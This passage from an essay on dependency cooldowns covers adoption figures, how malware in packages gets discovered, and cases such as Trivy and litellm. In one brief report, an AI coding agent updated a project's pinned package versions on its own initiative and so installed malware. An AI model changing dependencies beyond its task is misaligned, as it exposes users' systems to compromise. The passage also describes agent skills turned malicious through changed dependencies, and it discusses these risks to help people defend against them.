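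These results probably overstate the benefit of cooldowns somewhat. The set contains only attacks that someone discovered and documented, and all of them used stolen credentials to alter existing packages. A cooldown would not have stopped the small npm campaign that went unnoticed from August 2023. Still, the difference between 36 and 17 is large, and the cooldown did not depend on what evidence a package had published before.

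In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, ten months after Dependabot introduced its cooldown option, which delays updates to new releases, only 135 of them (9%) had turned it on, most often with a delay of seven days. In 43 of those, a warning from an automated security checker prompted the change. None of the 135 had dropped cooldowns entirely by then.

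If 9% of installations waited long enough, an R of 3 would fall only to about 2.7. As with release approval, bringing it below one would require preventing more than two-thirds of infections. Dependabot accounts for over 65% of automated dependency updates on GitHub, so its new default in July probably mattered more than the previous year of voluntary adoption.

Dependabot's default cooldown covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports that during the litellm attack, an AI coding agent updated a project's list of exact package versions on its own initiative and so installed the malware. Bloom estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer in a large company, and close to 350 on some developers' machines. A cooldown in the installer would cover agents too, but npm's is off by default, and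 pnpm's default allows a version still within the cooldown if no older one fits.

### Security fixes and the missing first user

Delays also hold back good releases. Dependabot addresses most of this problem by exempting security updates from its cooldown, but security fixes that nobody has labelled as such still arrive three days late.

*Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*, from the software security company Sonatype, objects to delays more generally. It argues that no waiting period is right for every release and that developers will learn to get around a rule that slows everything. Sonatype would rather judge each release on its merits, but it has a commercial interest in selling that service. Santos-Grueiro's figures suggest a short delay as a compromise. Extending the delay from one day to seven kept out only four more malicious releases, so a short delay gives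 most of the benefit while leaving developers less reason to avoid it.

A more serious worry is that if everyone waits, nobody will discover the malware, but discovery often doesn't depend on victims. Security companies examine new releases as they appear, and an outside researcher found the TanStack malware. Google Cloud (2026) also observes that people often discover malicious open-source packages much faster than other compromises of the software supply chain. But as Datadog points out, automated tools find only what their rules cover, and in GitGuardian's litellm case, unusual load on the machine revealed the infection.

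In the worst case, only victims would discover malware. If that took three hours when nobody waited to install new releases, it would take 30 hours when 90% of users waited, because the remaining 10% would need ten times as long to produce the same number of victims. A three-day cooldown would outlast those 30 hours, but a one-day cooldown would expire too soon. If 98% waited, discovery would take more than six days, and only the seven-day cooldown would still work. Cooldowns therefore depend on someone examining releases early. Hubs reduce that dependence when they scan releases before publishing them.

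Schneider, in *Dependency cooldowns*, thinks a cooldown would have stopped the axios and litellm attacks but treats the one on Trivy as different. In that attack, the attackers put malicious code behind existing version labels, so a tool that checked only a label's age would not have detected the change. Users can avoid this by specifying the exact content they want by its hash instead of its label.

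Agent skills have a similar problem, because a skill may download other packages each time it runs. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration from January 2026 in which a harmless skill became harmful after a change to a package it used. The skill's own files stayed the same, so neither a review nor a waiting period for the skill would have caught the change. They recommend that skill authors specify the exact version of every package a skill uses, which would take almost no effort.
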